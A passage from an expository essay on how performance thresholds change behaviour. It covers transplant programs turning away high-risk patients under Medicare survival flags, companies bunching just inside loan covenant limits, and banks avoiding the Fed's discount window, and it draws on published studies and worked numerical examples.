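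The flags did carry some information. Heaphy, Goldfarb and colleagues (2013) found in *Prognostic Value of SRTR Kidney Transplant Report Cards in the United States* that patients who had a transplant at a center that had met the criteria for a low rating in the previous period had a 40% higher risk of dying within a year. In Massie and Segev's last simulation, in which every center had its own level of risk, 94% of flagged centers were worse than the median, but only 32% were among the worst 5%. Whether a flag counts as false therefore depends on how poor a program's results must be before the overseer wants it flagged. In simulations by Kasiske and colleagues, 97% of the programs flagged under the original rule had a true failure rate above the expected one, but only 62% had a rate more than 50% above it.

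### What programs did after a flag

Flagged programs performed fewer transplants. Schold, Buccini and colleagues (2013), in *The Association of Center Performance Evaluations and Kidney Transplant Volume*, followed 203 kidney centers through six reports from 2007 to 2009. The 46 centers that received at least one low rating performed on average 22.4 fewer transplants, while the others performed 7.8 more. White, Zinsser and colleagues (2015) found the largest fall. At programs that stayed out of compliance with Medicare's conditions, kidney transplants dropped by 38% between 2006 and 2011, and transplants of "expanded criteria" kidneys, which come from older or less healthy donors and are more likely to fail, dropped by 55%.

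Kidney transplant centers with more low ratings were less likely to grow. Schold, Buccini and colleagues (2014), in *Association between Kidney Transplant Center Performance and the Survival Benefit of Transplantation*, compared each center's volume in reports from 2003 and 2010. Volume had grown at about 73% of centers with no low ratings, 60% of those with one or two, and 43% of those with three or more.

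Waiting lists changed too. Schold, Buccini and colleagues (2016) studied about 316,000 people waiting for a kidney between 2007 and 2014. Centers with low ratings removed 68 patients per 1,000 patient-years as "too sick" or for "other" reasons, compared with about 45 elsewhere. After a center received a low rating, its removals rose and its transplants fell. Deaths among the removed patients also fell, which suggests that the centers began removing healthier people. If so, some of those people could have benefited from a kidney. But a center that reviews its procedures after a bad rating may also update a neglected list, and a label such as "other" isn't enough to tell whether that happened.

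Staff described the same change. In a survey of 63 transplant workers cited by Mildebrath and colleagues, people at flagged programs were significantly more likely than those at unflagged programs to say they had become more restrictive about both patients and donors. The sample is small, but unlike the heart surgeons' surveys, it has a comparison group that worked under the same rule.

Flagged children's heart programs were slower to fall behind in total listings. Cleveland Clinic's *Evaluating Pediatric Heart Transplant Center Performances* (2021) summarizes a study of data from 2009 to 2018, which found that flagged centers immediately listed fewer high-risk children, such as those on a ventilator or needing a second transplant. Their total listings were about the same as other centers' for two years and dropped below them only three to six years after the flag. Shahnawaz Amdani, the cardiologist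 who led the study, called the findings correlative and said that nobody could measure what happened to the children who were not listed.

### Refusal, or patients going elsewhere

All of these studies compare flagged programs with unflagged ones, and the differences may not come only from doctors' fear of oversight, because patients and insurers can also see the flags. Schold and colleagues found in 2013 that low-rated centers treated fewer privately insured patients, as one would expect if insurers were steering people away. Their 2014 study found that volume changed significantly with low ratings only in the regions with the most competing centers, where patients could most easily go elsewhere. A Medicare official gave another explanation, that flagged programs cut back while they "regroup to improve their outcomes", which may be a good use of a flag.

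White and colleagues looked for evidence that programs were avoiding the sickest patients, the most worrying explanation, and found no clear sign of it. The predicted risk of kidney transplants rose nationally over the decade as recipients became older and heavier, and from these trends they could not conclude that the rule had systematically reduced opportunities for marginal patients. A national average can still hide avoidance at a few dozen programs. Programs that stayed in compliance also performed 638 more transplants, offsetting most of the 766 lost at noncompliant ones. However, flagged programs put fewer people from low-income neighborhoods on their waiting lists, which White and colleagues thought was probably due in part to stricter selection.

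The clearest evidence that programs refused organs to avoid flags comes from programs not yet flagged, because their refusals can't be explained by patients avoiding flagged centers. When a kidney becomes available, a center has an hour to decide whether to accept it for a given patient, and it need not tell the patient if it declines. One transplant director told the New York Times in 2012, "You can always find a reason to turn organs down." Medicare's formula for expected deaths was public, so a center could track its own ratio of actual to expected deaths between reports. Ng reconstructed that ratio for every offer from 2003 to 2012 and compared centers at the same ratio before and after the rule began. Centers with low ratios served as the control group, since they were unlikely to be flagged. At a ratio of 1.5, centers became 22% less likely to accept a kidney, and they cut back more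 on riskier pairings of patient and kidney.

However, Ng found little change in one-year deaths among everyone who had received an offer, and concluded that the rule mainly redistributed transplants. This limits the estimate of forgone value but does not reduce it to zero, because much of a kidney's benefit comes after the first year. In the 2014 study by Schold and colleagues, patients who received a transplant at a low-rated center had a survival rate 5 percentage points higher after one year than patients who received no transplant, and 21 points higher after five years. The gap between high-rated and low-rated centers was only about 1 point after one year and 5 points after five. After adjustment for age, diagnosis and other differences, patients who received a transplant at a low-rated center had a 60% lower death rate than those who stayed on the list. Doctors choose whom to transplant,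 so part of that advantage may reflect healthier patients. Even so, a patient with no other center available would probably do much better if a low-rated center accepted them for a transplant than if it refused them.

### Why refusing patients can be rational

Kasiske and colleagues, most of whom worked at the registry that computes the expected deaths, call avoiding suitable high-risk patients to escape scrutiny "ill-conceived and ineffective." Their judgment assumes that the registry has measured and adjusted for the risk, in which case such patients do not hurt a program's rating on average. The researchers cite data on kidney programs in which performing more high-risk transplants had no relationship with the overall evaluation.

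This argument is about averages, but a program that could lose its funding also has to worry about bad luck. Mildebrath and colleagues modeled a lung transplant program to find out whether refusal could make sense.

1. The model sorts patients into classes. Each class has two chances of death within a year, the registry's estimate e and the program's own estimate c, and patients of each class arrive at a known average rate.
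2. The program chooses what share of each class to accept.
3. For any choice, the model estimates how the actual and expected deaths would vary in each 2.5-year window.
4. The program picks the shares that give the most transplants while keeping the chance of a flag in each window below a level it has chosen, such as 3%.

For a large program the 1.5 ratio is the condition that matters. If it accepts N patients of one class, the distance between its deaths and the limit has

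average = N × (1.5e − c)

standard deviation = √(N × [(1.5e − c)² + c(1 − c)])

and to keep the chance of a flag at 3%, the average must be about 1.9 standard deviations. If the two estimates agree at 10%, then 100 patients give an average distance of 5 deaths and a standard deviation of 3.0, which is not enough. With 200 patients the figures are 10 and 4.3, which is. A large program with accurate risk adjustment is therefore safer if it accepts more patients.

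A small program has a different problem. It relies on the rule that deaths must exceed expectations by more than 3 before it is flagged, and that allowance doesn't grow with the number of patients. Each patient makes the number of deaths more uncertain, and the sickest patients add the most uncertainty. Suppose that over one window a program could transplant 90 patients who each have a 2% chance of dying and 10 who each have a 20% chance, and that both the registry and the program know these chances exactly.

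| High-risk patients accepted | Total transplants | Expected deaths | Deaths that bring a flag | Chance of a flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 10 | 100 | 3.8 | 8 | 3.1% |
| 5 | 95 | 2.8 | 7 | 1.9% |
| None | 90 | 1.8 | 5 | 3.5% |

If the program will tolerate no more than a 2% chance of a flag, it has to turn away some high-risk patients, even though the risk adjustment is perfect. But if it refuses all ten, its chance of a flag is higher than before it refused anyone, because the number of deaths that triggers a flag has fallen from 8 to 5.

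Mildebrath and colleagues found both effects in their model. They invented three programs, with roughly 57, 84 and 203 patients arriving per window, and gave each perfectly accurate risk estimates. Under the transplant network's own flagging criteria, which are easier to trigger than Medicare's, the best policy was to accept everyone if the program tolerated more than about a 4% chance of a flag. Below that level, the number of transplants under the best policy dropped almost at once by about 20% and then kept falling. Medicare's criteria gave a similar pattern, with the drop starting at about 2%. In a simplified version of the model, the best policy accepts or rejects whole classes of patients, with at most one class accepted in part.

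Cutting volume makes a false positive more likely when it shrinks the program's margin faster than it shrinks the uncertainty. If a program that expects 20 deaths halves its volume across the board, it would expect 10, and by the arithmetic above its chance of a false positive would rise from 1.3% to 4.9%. Mildebrath and colleagues conclude that refusing patients could increase a program's risk of a penalty unless the program forecasts with great care.

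The model also bears on the dispute over why flagged programs shrank. Suppose a program sees two patients a week and accepts 85% of them. If a flag drives away a quarter of its patients, the program in the model accepts only 81.6% of the rest to hold its risk steady, and weekly transplants fall from 1.70 to 1.22. If it had kept accepting 85%, they would have fallen to about 1.28, so stricter selection accounts for only a small part of the decline.

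The model shows that refusing patients can be rational, but it is not evidence that programs did so. It leaves out waiting times and organ quality, and assumes that a program can predict deaths well. The patient classes came from people Houston Methodist had already accepted for its list. Surgeons said the people it had declined were generally those at highest risk, so experiments using these classes may understate the pressure to refuse. Mildebrath and colleagues also point out that some refusals serve the rule's purpose. If a program really does worse than average with a certain kind of patient, that patient may live longer at another program, if they can travel there.

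### Which programs bear the burden

In the model, medium-sized programs had to refuse a larger share of patients than small or large ones to keep the same 3% chance of a flag. Small programs have few deaths, so the number cannot vary much, and in large programs good and bad luck largely cancel out. However, Massie and Segev found most false positives at high-volume centers, and Ng found the strongest refusals at low-volume ones.

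The simulation fits the model if a center's size is measured by expected deaths instead of transplants. Kidney patients die much less often than lung patients. In 2012 American centers performed about 16,500 kidney transplants, or roughly 65 each, and about 3 in 100 recipients died per year. The average center would therefore expect only about 5 deaths in a window, and a center with three times as many transplants would expect 15. The chance of a false positive is near its peak throughout that range. If the simulated centers resembled kidney centers, most of the "high-volume" ones would have been medium-sized by expected deaths, while a busy lung program can expect enough deaths to get past the peak.

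The doctors in Ng's study may not have been reacting to the full rule. Surgeons followed the ratio of actual to expected deaths but did not closely follow the statistical test, because they lacked data on other centers. At a center that expects one death, a second death gives an alarming ratio of 2.0, but Medicare would not flag the center until the fifth. Small centers may therefore have been turning down kidneys to avoid flags that the rest of the rule already made unlikely. If so, telling each center its actual chance of a flag would have restored some transplants while barely weakening oversight.

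### Loosening the threshold, then repealing the rule

Raising the threshold reduces false positives but lets more bad programs go unflagged. When Mildebrath and colleagues raised the multiplier in their medium-sized program from 1.5 to about 2, most of the pressure to refuse patients disappeared. For a program with 10 expected deaths, raising the multiplier from 1.5 to 2 moves the flag from 16 deaths to 21. This cuts an average program's chance of a false positive from 4.9% to 0.2%, but it also cuts the chance of catching a program with twice the expected death rate from 84% to 44%.

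In May 2016, Medicare partly relaxed its standard. It kept the threshold of 1.5 for the lesser deficiency but raised the threshold that put funding at risk to 1.85. Survival had improved across the country since 2007, which the agency said had made the standard "increasingly stringent". It also acted out of concern that programs might be avoiding organs they thought would hurt their figures. On data published in December 2015, the change reduced the number of programs at the more serious level from 18 to 13.

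Kasiske and colleagues rejected the first reason. As outcomes improve, expected deaths fall, and a program with few expected deaths is flagged only at a higher ratio of actual to expected deaths. A program with 6 expected deaths is flagged at 11 actual deaths, a ratio of 1.8, while a program with 1 expected death is flagged at 5. They also doubted that the change would lead to more transplants, and warned that patients suffer when poor programs have too little incentive to improve. In their simulations, the new threshold flagged 29% of programs whose true failure rate was more than one and a half times the expected rate, down from 35%.

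Kasiske and colleagues also opposed excluding high-risk transplants from the figures, as New York did for heart-attack patients in shock. If Medicare stopped counting kidneys in the worst 15% by the registry's quality score, those just above the cutoff would become the riskiest still counted, and programs might start to avoid them instead. Programs that handle the hardest cases well would also lose credit for them. The transplant network was considering a partial lottery, in which it would review every program with extreme results, half of those with moderately poor results and a tenth of the remaining programs with worse-than-expected results. Kasiske and colleagues found that this would produce more false positives and catch fewer poor programs than the network's existing criteria. They preferred to improve the data used for risk adjustment and explain the adjustment better to programs.

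Medicare repealed its survival thresholds entirely, effective 29 November 2019. Mildebrath and colleagues attribute the repeal to widespread criticism from transplant professionals and to growing evidence that the rule was associated with fewer transplants for some patients. The network continued to flag programs under its own criteria, which had identified 70 programs in the December 2015 data, compared with 32 under Medicare's. Its penalties are usually milder, mostly reviews and help with improvement, but it can expel a program, and Medicare pays only programs that belong to it. In the decision rule, the repeal lowered C but did not bring d to zero.

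### Indicators that reward transplants

Medicare's rule counted only patients who had received a transplant, so refusing a patient never hurt a program's figures, and neither did a patient's death on the waiting list. *Association Between Declined Offers of Deceased Donor Kidney Allograft and Outcomes* criticizes oversight for focusing on short-term survival after a transplant when patients on the list would gain most from an early one. Schold's *Regulation and Accountable Care in Kidney Transplantation* proposes to fix this by adding indicators that reward growth in transplants. Kasiske and colleagues also wanted programs to be held accountable for how often they accept suitable organs.

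Overseers have since moved in this direction. They now judge transplant centers on deaths before transplant and on how often they accept offered organs, as well as on survival afterwards, according to *Variability in clinical triggers for organ donation referrals*. A center that declines usable kidneys to protect its survival figures now risks a flag for declining too many. This pressure helps only patients already on the waiting list. A center can still refuse to list a very ill person, and may have more reason to do so than before if it is worried about its figure for deaths before transplant.

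Each added indicator also adds a chance of a false positive. The network now measures survival of the transplanted organ separately for the first 90 days and for the rest of the first year. *An evaluation of the organ procurement and transplantation network's expanded post-transplant performance metrics* predicts that this will bring significantly more flags. Splitting the year leaves fewer failures in each part, so a random run of bad outcomes is more likely to look like a pattern. The two figures also tend to move in opposite directions, so a program that does well on one is more likely to be flagged on the other.

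Medicare itself has applied volume indicators to a different group, the organizations that recover organs from donors. Under a 2020 rule, it judges them on how many potential donors become actual donors and how many organs reach patients, aiming to increase transplants by 2030. Many of them were below the benchmarks in 2023, and the worst could lose their certification and be replaced by better performers.

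These indicators need a reliable count of the opportunities an organization had. Rosenthal (2026), in *Statistical Behavior of the Rank-order and Tiering Metric*, argues that Medicare's count of potential donors is too crude because it includes people whose medical condition rules out donation. He simulated the effect of that error 10,000 times. At least two organizations changed performance tier in every run, and the median number that changed was ten. For an organization near a boundary, the tier that decides its certification may therefore depend partly on how many people in its area died with conditions that made donation impossible.

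## Companies near the limits in their loan agreements

A company negotiates the thresholds in its loan agreements, whereas Medicare imposed its rule on transplant programs. Lenders want to know early if a borrower is getting into trouble, so most loan agreements contain *financial covenants*, in which the borrower promises to keep certain accounting figures within set limits. Roberts and Sufi (2009), in *Control Rights and Capital Structure*, found at least one financial covenant in almost 97% of 3,603 agreements with American public companies.

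The most common loan covenant limits a company's debt to a multiple, such as 4.0, of its annual earnings, usually measured before interest, taxes, depreciation and amortization (EBITDA).

| Situation | Debt | Earnings | Ratio | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | $380m | $100m | 3.80 | Complies |
| Earnings slip by 6% | $380m | $94m | 4.04 | Breach |
| Company borrows $30m for a factory | $410m | $100m | 4.10 | Breach |
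| Company borrows for the factory and cuts research by $5m | $410m | $105m | 3.90 | Complies |

Research spending lowers EBITDA immediately, but the cost of a factory does not, because EBITDA leaves out depreciation. If debt is limited to 4.0 times EBITDA, cutting $1 million of research makes as much room under the limit as borrowing $4 million less. A manager who needs room quickly has a reason to cut research first, even if the research is worth more than the factory.

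Banks usually check the figures every quarter. A company over the limit is in default even if it has never missed a payment, and the lender may demand the whole loan back and refuse further credit. Lenders rarely do this and instead use the threat to bargain over new terms, according to *Creditor Control Rights, Corporate Governance, and Firm Value* (Nini, Smith and Sufi, 2009). When Digital Generation Systems breached a debt limit in 2005, its lenders excused the breach but cut its credit line from $15.0 million to $4.5 million, raised its interest rate by one percentage point and halved its allowance for capital spending. The company had very strong cash flows the following year.

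### How often sound companies breach

Dichev and Skinner (*Large–Sample Evidence on the Debt Covenant Hypothesis*, 2002) found that lenders set loan covenants tightly as "trip wires", and that breaches are relatively common and don't necessarily signal distress. More than a quarter of the public companies that Roberts and Sufi studied breached a covenant between 1996 and 2005. A company with a BB credit rating, just below investment grade, had a 7% chance of breaching a covenant within a year, but only about a 1% chance of missing a payment.

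Griffin, Nini and Smith (2023), in *Losing Control?*, estimated how many breaches were false positives. They read company filings from 1997 to 2019 to see what lenders did after each new breach. If the lender raised the interest rate, reduced the loan, required repayment or forced the company to sell assets or raise capital, they counted the company as distressed. Otherwise, they counted the breach as a false positive. More than half of the breaches were false positives. Some of these may have been companies in trouble whose lenders excused them, but on average the false positives had less debt and more cash than the other companies in breach.

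### What a breach costs

The cost of a flag (C in the decision rule) can be high even though lenders excuse most breaches. Roberts and Sufi found that companies were adding debt worth 0.8% of their assets each quarter before a breach, and reducing it by 0.25% two quarters after. Only 4% left their lender within those two quarters, presumably because other lenders offered no better terms. In Nini and colleagues' data, the chance that a company forced out its chief executive rose from about 1.5% before a breach to roughly 4% in the quarter after it. Adler (2021) notes in *Financial Covenants, Firm Financing, and Investment* that even if the lender changes nothing, managers must spend time updating reports and justifying their strategy to outsiders.

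Investment also falls after a breach, by about 13% according to Chava and Roberts (2008), in *How Does Financing Impact Investment?* Companies in breach are usually doing badly and might have invested less anyway, so Chava and Roberts compared companies just on either side of the limit. If the covenant requires a net worth (assets minus debts) of at least $1 billion, a company with $1.05 billion should be much like one with $0.95 billion, except that the second has given its lender control.

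This comparison works only if companies cannot choose which side of the limit they land on, and companies that avoid flags are trying to choose. *Measurement Error when Estimating Covenant Violations* (2024) repeated the analysis with the ratios and limits that companies reported, and again found lower investment after a breach. But when it dropped the 2.3% of observations furthest from the limit, the estimated fall shrank by more than two-thirds, and among companies within 50% of the limit the fall disappeared. Breaches are associated with lower investment, but the evidence that they cause it is now much weaker.

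### Bunching just inside the limit

Dichev and Skinner looked for avoidance in Dealscan, a commercial database of loan agreements. Because Dealscan records the limits, they could directly measure each company's distance from its limit, called *slack*. Earlier researchers had mostly inferred slack from how much debt a company carried, which turned out to be a poor guide. Dichev and Skinner studied covenants on net worth and on the current ratio (short-term assets divided by short-term debts), because companies calculate these in fairly standard ways. They found unusually many companies just inside their limits and unusually few just outside.

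Economists call this pattern *bunching*. Suppose we sort companies into narrow bands by slack, and the bands some way from the limit hold about 100 companies each. If the band just inside the limit holds 140 and the band just outside holds 60, then about 40 companies probably would have breached the limit but did something to avoid it. The ambulance response times that piled up at eight minutes in England were the same kind of evidence.

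Bunching can have other causes, though. Lenders who set tight limits put many companies just inside them from the start, although ordinary ups and downs in business should soon carry some of these companies over the line. A lender can also loosen a limit before a company crosses it. If a company is heading for a ratio of 4.3 against a limit of 4.0, and its bank raises the limit to 4.5, the company will be just inside the new limit without having changed anything. This is probably common, since *Measurement Error when Estimating Covenant Violations* cites a finding that borrowers and lenders renegotiated 73% of loans at least once, and that about half of the renegotiations changed covenants. A company may also have responded as the lender hoped, perhaps by selling a subsidiary it should have sold years before. Bunching therefore suggests that somebody acted to prevent a breach, but we can't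 tell from it who acted or whether anything valuable was lost.

Bordeman and Demerjian (2022), in *Do Borrowers Intentionally Avoid Covenant Violations?*, repeated Dichev and Skinner's study and got consistent results. The finding mostly held when they varied the way of calculating slack, the statistical test and the width of the bands, though it was sensitive to band width. It also held for 2000–2019 as a whole, but not for limits on debt relative to EBITDA. This exception is important because Adler found such limits in 51% of loan contracts. Bordeman and Demerjian suggest that companies have more incentive to avoid breaching some covenants than others, and can avoid some breaches more easily. On that view, Dichev and Skinner showed that companies avoid breaching some covenants, but their finding does not extend to the covenant that binds the most borrowers.

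The exception may come from the data instead. Each loan contract defines earnings in its own way, often adding back costs that standard accounts deduct. A company might have a ratio of 3.9 under its contract and 4.3 in a commercial database. If such errors are large, companies that are just inside the limit appear on both sides of it in the database, which hides the bunching. *Measurement Error when Estimating Covenant Violations* tested this with 18,217 covenants for which the companies had disclosed both the limit and their actual figure. Nearly 96% of the breaches implied by the databases had not happened. With the actual figures, 30.0% of the observations in one sample were in the band just inside the limit and 0.6% were in the band just outside. The sample covered net worth, the current ratio and debt to EBITDA, and the bunching was also significant for debt to EBITDA on its own.

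This restores support for the claim that companies (or their lenders) act to prevent breaches of the most common covenant. Companies choose whether to disclose these figures, so the sample might overrepresent those with good news. The researchers checked for this and thought it unlikely, partly because companies rarely started or stopped disclosing.

### From the accounts to the business

A company close to its limit can change its accounts (reporting distortion), for example by assuming that fewer customers will fail to pay their bills. It can also change its business (real distortion) by cutting research, investment or borrowing. Vishay Intertechnology, an electronics manufacturer, openly described real distortion in its annual report for 2010. It expected to stay within its covenants, partly through "deferral of capital expenditures and other discretionary spending".

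Adler measured how much investment companies give up before any breach. The study covers American public companies from 1997 to 2014 and finds that they borrow and invest less as they approach the limit on debt relative to earnings. The predicted fall in the investment rate, in percentage points, is

0.2 × ln(old distance from the limit ÷ new distance)

The typical company in the study owed $260 million, earned $100 million, had a debt limit of 3.5 times earnings and invested 4.3% of its assets a year. In the next table, the last row (a 25% fall in earnings) is Adler's example, and the other rows use the same formula.

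| Fall in earnings | Debt to earnings | Distance from the limit | Predicted cut in investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.60 | 0.90 | None |
| 10% | 2.89 | 0.61 | 2% |
| 20% | 3.25 | 0.25 | 6% |
| 25% | 3.47 | 0.03 | 15% |

These cuts are in addition to any caused directly by lower earnings. The 15% figure is for a company so close to its limit that 26% lower earnings would put it over. The size of that figure depends on the logarithm, which grows very quickly as the distance approaches zero. But Adler also compared companies in separate distance bands without assuming this formula, and again found the largest cuts among companies within 0.25 of the limit.

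Adler presents several findings against the alternative explanation that falling earnings meant companies had fewer projects worth funding. Companies near the limit issued more shares and drew down their cash, which they would hardly need to do if they had nothing worth investing in. Among companies that moved from loans with only net worth covenants to loans with an earnings covenant, distance from the future earnings limit had no significant effect on investment before the change, but it did afterwards. The effect was also stronger in companies that had never borrowed from their lenders before, and so could expect less patience after a breach.

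The main weakness of Adler's study is its data, which come from the same kind of databases that produced so many false breaches. Purely random errors would make the effect look smaller than it is. But *Measurement Error when Estimating Covenant Violations* found larger errors for companies that were making losses or had high debt relative to earnings. Such companies may invest less for other reasons, so the errors could also exaggerate the effect. Adler's study is a working paper, and its estimate is best treated as rough.

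The choice between accounting and real changes depends partly on how closely others check the accounts. Adler found that companies with more apparent room to adjust their accounts cut investment less as they approached the limit. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act reduced that room in 2002, after the Enron and WorldCom scandals, by tightening American rules on auditing and making executives answerable for their companies' accounts. In *Impact of proximity to debt covenant violation on earnings management*, Franz, HassabElnaby and Lobo (2014) found that companies with a strong incentive to avoid a breach relied more on accounting changes before the act and more on real ones afterwards. Total distortion rose after the act.

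Franz and colleagues compare periods before and after a law that applied to every public company, so other changes in those years could have contributed. Real distortion is also hard to measure. Researchers usually estimate what a company would normally spend and treat any shortfall as distortion, but a company may spend less because it is short of money. Still, the result agrees with a survey by Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal soon after the law, in which finance executives were much more willing to cut spending than to change an accounting assumption.

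If so, stricter checks on reporting can increase forgone value. Dyreng, Hillegeist and Penalva (2022), in *Earnings Management to Avoid Debt Covenant Violations and Future Performance*, compared companies that breached a covenant with similar companies that had been just as likely to breach but did not. They found little evidence that accounting distortion cost shareholders much. Shareholders of companies that used it to avoid a breach did better on average than shareholders of companies that breached without trying it. Shareholders ended up worse off when companies tried real distortion and still breached. Lenders see accounting distortion differently, because they agreed to the loan on the understanding that a breach would give them a warning, and a company that adjusts its accounts removes that warning.

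Managers have less room to explain a missed earnings target than a breached loan limit. A company can show its bank confidential figures and ask it to excuse the breach, but it cannot do that with thousands of shareholders. Executives in the Graham survey said they would be less willing to fund a good project if it meant missing the earnings forecast, while Adler's data show what companies actually spent. Both suggest that companies give up projects to stay within a financial target or limit.

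### How much of the lost investment was worth making

Covenants exist partly because managers sometimes invest badly, and some of the investment that companies cancel would have lost money. Chava and Roberts found that investment fell most after a breach in companies where lenders had the most reason for concern. It fell by 1.7% of capital a quarter among companies with no previous dealings with their lender, compared with 0.2% among long-standing customers. It fell by 2.1% among companies with plenty of cash and by 0.2% among the others. They infer that lenders were stopping managers from spending spare cash on poor projects.

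Adler found that among companies approaching a limit, those with little cash cut back more than those with plenty. This suggests that these companies weren't mainly giving up poor projects, because then we would expect the cash-rich ones to cut back most, as they did in Chava and Roberts's study. Companies with little cash cannot pay for a project themselves if the bank withdraws credit, so they have more reason to be careful even when the project is good. The comparison isn't perfect, because Adler studied companies before a breach and Chava and Roberts studied them after one.

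A change in accounting rules provides better evidence that some of the lost projects were good. During the financial crisis, the standard SFAS 160 loosened many covenants by changing how companies calculated their figures. *Do Debt Covenants Constrain Leverage Prior to Violation?* reports that companies near a breach then took on more debt, and that financially healthy companies accounted for the increase. Their investment also began to track their opportunities more closely, which suggests that the new debt paid for legitimate projects. Because lending was very unusual during the crisis, the effect might be larger or smaller in normal times.

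Lenders also appear to do some good once they have control. Nini and colleagues found that operating cash flow, which had been falling for five quarters, recovered right after a breach, and that shares then outperformed comparable investments by about 5% a year. But Dyreng and colleagues concluded that breaches are costly for shareholders. These findings can both be true if companies recover after a breach but would have done better without one. A manager deciding whether to avoid a breach cares about how the company would do with and without it, and that comparison favours avoiding it.

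Adler estimates that covenants reduced the sampled companies' total investment by about 4%, and that 78% of the reduction came from companies holding back before a breach. In a separate economic model, the reduction is 14%. I would not read either figure as lost value, because some of the cancelled projects were bad, and because both calculations compare actual investment with investment in an imaginary world where the limits never constrain companies. Covenants also make borrowing cheaper, according to research that Adler cites, so some other projects would not happen without them.

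### Fewer and looser covenants

A badly chosen limit hurts both sides of a loan, so both have a reason to fix it. Between the late 1990s and 2016, the average number of financial covenants in a loan to an American public company fell from roughly 2.75 to just above 1.5. The tightest remaining covenant also had about three times as much slack. Lenders relied less on balance-sheet figures such as net worth and more on cash flow, which seems to distinguish distressed companies from sound ones slightly better. Griffin and colleagues found that the share of sound companies that breached in a year fell from over 5% to under 0.5%. But the share of distressed companies that breached also fell, from above 70% to around 50%, so lenders got a warning in fewer of these cases.

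Suppose 40 out of 1,000 borrowers are distressed, which is close to the average in Griffin's data. Under the older covenants, about 48 sound companies would breach and 12 distressed ones would go unnoticed. Under the newer ones, those numbers would be about 5 and 20. The newer covenants therefore produce 43 fewer false positives but miss 8 more distressed companies, so lenders benefit if missing a distressed company costs them less than about five times as much as a false positive.

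Griffin and colleagues estimate that when a company goes bankrupt without an earlier breach, its creditors recover roughly 10 percentage points less of what it owes them. On a debt of $100 million, that is $10 million, so each false positive would have to cost nearly $2 million for the change to break even. That seems high for a review that ends with the lender changing nothing. But their count of false positives includes only companies that breached. A sound company that cancels a good project to stay at 3.9 never breaches, so it appears in the data as a company that was correctly not flagged. If looser limits let such companies invest, the change may be worth more than the fall in false positives suggests.

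## Banks that avoid emergency loans and leave their reserves unused

A company that breaches a loan covenant can explain itself to its lender in private. A bank has thousands of depositors and creditors who can withdraw their money within hours, too quickly for the bank to reassure them all. Regulators let a sound bank borrow from the central bank when it runs short of cash, and use capital it set aside in better years when it makes losses. Banks have been reluctant to do either because both can make a bank look weak, and officials have had little success in reassuring them.

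### How the two tools work

The Federal Reserve (the Fed) makes emergency loans to banks through a facility called the *discount window*. Even a sound bank can run out of cash, because its loans take years to be repaid while its depositors may want their money back today. It can then borrow from the Fed, often overnight, using some of its loans or securities as collateral.

Until 2003 the Fed lent to banks at less than the market rate, and a bank first had to show that it had exhausted its private sources of funds. Anyone who learned of a loan could infer that the bank could not borrow elsewhere. In 2003 the Fed began charging sound banks more than its target for the market rate and stopped asking why they wanted the money, so a loan should have become a much weaker sign of trouble.

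The Fed didn't name the borrowers, but outsiders could sometimes guess. It published weekly lending totals for each of its 12 districts, and a large loan in a small district could have gone to only a few banks. *Discount Window Stigma during the 2007-2008 Financial Crisis* (Armantier, Ghysels and colleagues, 2011) also cites press leaks. In August 2007 the Financial Times reported that Deutsche Bank had used the discount window on the previous business day. According to an official report cited in the paper, a BBC leak about emergency funding was instrumental in the collapse of the British bank Northern Rock.

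Capital, the second tool, is mostly shareholders' money, and it absorbs a bank's losses. Regulators measure it against the bank's assets, counting risky assets more heavily. International rules set a minimum of 4.5% for the strongest kind of capital and add a *buffer* of at least 2.5%, which banks are supposed to use in bad times. In the crisis of 2007–09, banks cut lending while still paying dividends, so the rules now restrict dividends and some bonuses once a bank starts using its buffer. A bank at 7.5% faces no such limits, but a bank at 6.9% does, and investors will notice. The restriction keeps money in the bank during bad times, but it also gives the bank a reason not to use the buffer.

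A similar rule, the *liquidity coverage ratio*, requires a bank to hold enough cash and easily sold assets to cover the money that could leave in a 30-day crisis. If a bank must plan for outflows of $100 billion and holds $105 billion in such assets, its ratio is 105%. If it then spends $10 billion on an unexpected need and its planned outflows don't change, the ratio drops to 95%, below the normal minimum of 100%.

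### What banks paid to avoid the Fed in 2007–2008

In August 2007, as banks struggled to borrow from each other, the Fed halved the penalty on discount window loans and lengthened their maximum term from overnight to 30 days. It also said it would regard borrowing as a sign of strength. Few banks borrowed, but that alone proves little, since they might have found cheaper money elsewhere.

The Fed provided a better test in December 2007, when it began auctioning loans through a new program, the Term Auction Facility. Sound banks could use either facility and had to pledge the same collateral for both. The Fed accepted bids from the highest rate downward until the money ran out, and every winner paid the lowest accepted rate.

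Suppose the discount window charges 2.50%. A bank that bids 2.40% either wins and pays no more than 2.40%, or loses and borrows at the window for 2.50%. If it bids 2.90%, it may have to pay 2.80%. A bank that doesn't mind using the window therefore has no reason to bid above the window's rate. The auction loans were, if anything, slightly worse, because banks could not repay them early and had to wait three days for the money.

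Armantier and colleagues examined 21 auctions involving 185 banks and found that about 56% of the bids were above the discount window's rate. Half of the banks that ever bid above that rate did so in at least two-thirds of the auctions they entered, so these were not occasional mistakes. A bank might bid high without expecting to pay much, but from March 2008 most auctions settled above the window's rate, so high bidders knew they were likely to pay more than they would at the window.

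The researchers also compared the window's rate with rates in two private markets. The table gives the average premium, in basis points (hundredths of a percentage point), when banks bid or paid more than the window charged.

| Period | Fed auctions | Short-term debt backed by pools of loans | Short-term loans secured on securities |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2007 to September 2008 | 44 | 42 | 46 |
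| Late March to early September 2008 | 35 | 40 | 17 |
| Just after the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed | 143 | 117 | 117 |

The auction figures are the most convincing because the two kinds of Fed loan were so similar. These figures are also lower bounds, since a bank that bid 44 basis points extra might have been willing to bid more.

A premium of 44 basis points on a 28-day loan of $100 million costs a bank about $34,000. If being discovered at the window would cost the bank $500 million in lost deposits and more expensive credit, it would be worth paying $34,000 to avoid a 7 in 100,000 chance of discovery. In the decision rule, a very small chance of discovery, d, is therefore enough to keep a bank away when the cost of discovery, C, is large.

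The bids are consistent with banks fearing that others would discover they had borrowed. Banks in the New York district, where outsiders had more trouble identifying a borrower, were about 20% less likely to bid above the window's rate. Banks with better confidential ratings from their supervisors were not measurably less likely to avoid the window.

The extra interest that banks paid in the auctions went to the Fed, so it was mostly a transfer rather than lost value. The public loses when a bank delays borrowing and sells assets at low prices, or when it holds on to cash and lends less. Liberty Street Economics (2014), the New York Fed's research blog, describes both risks, but the auction data do not measure either.

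### The window after the crisis

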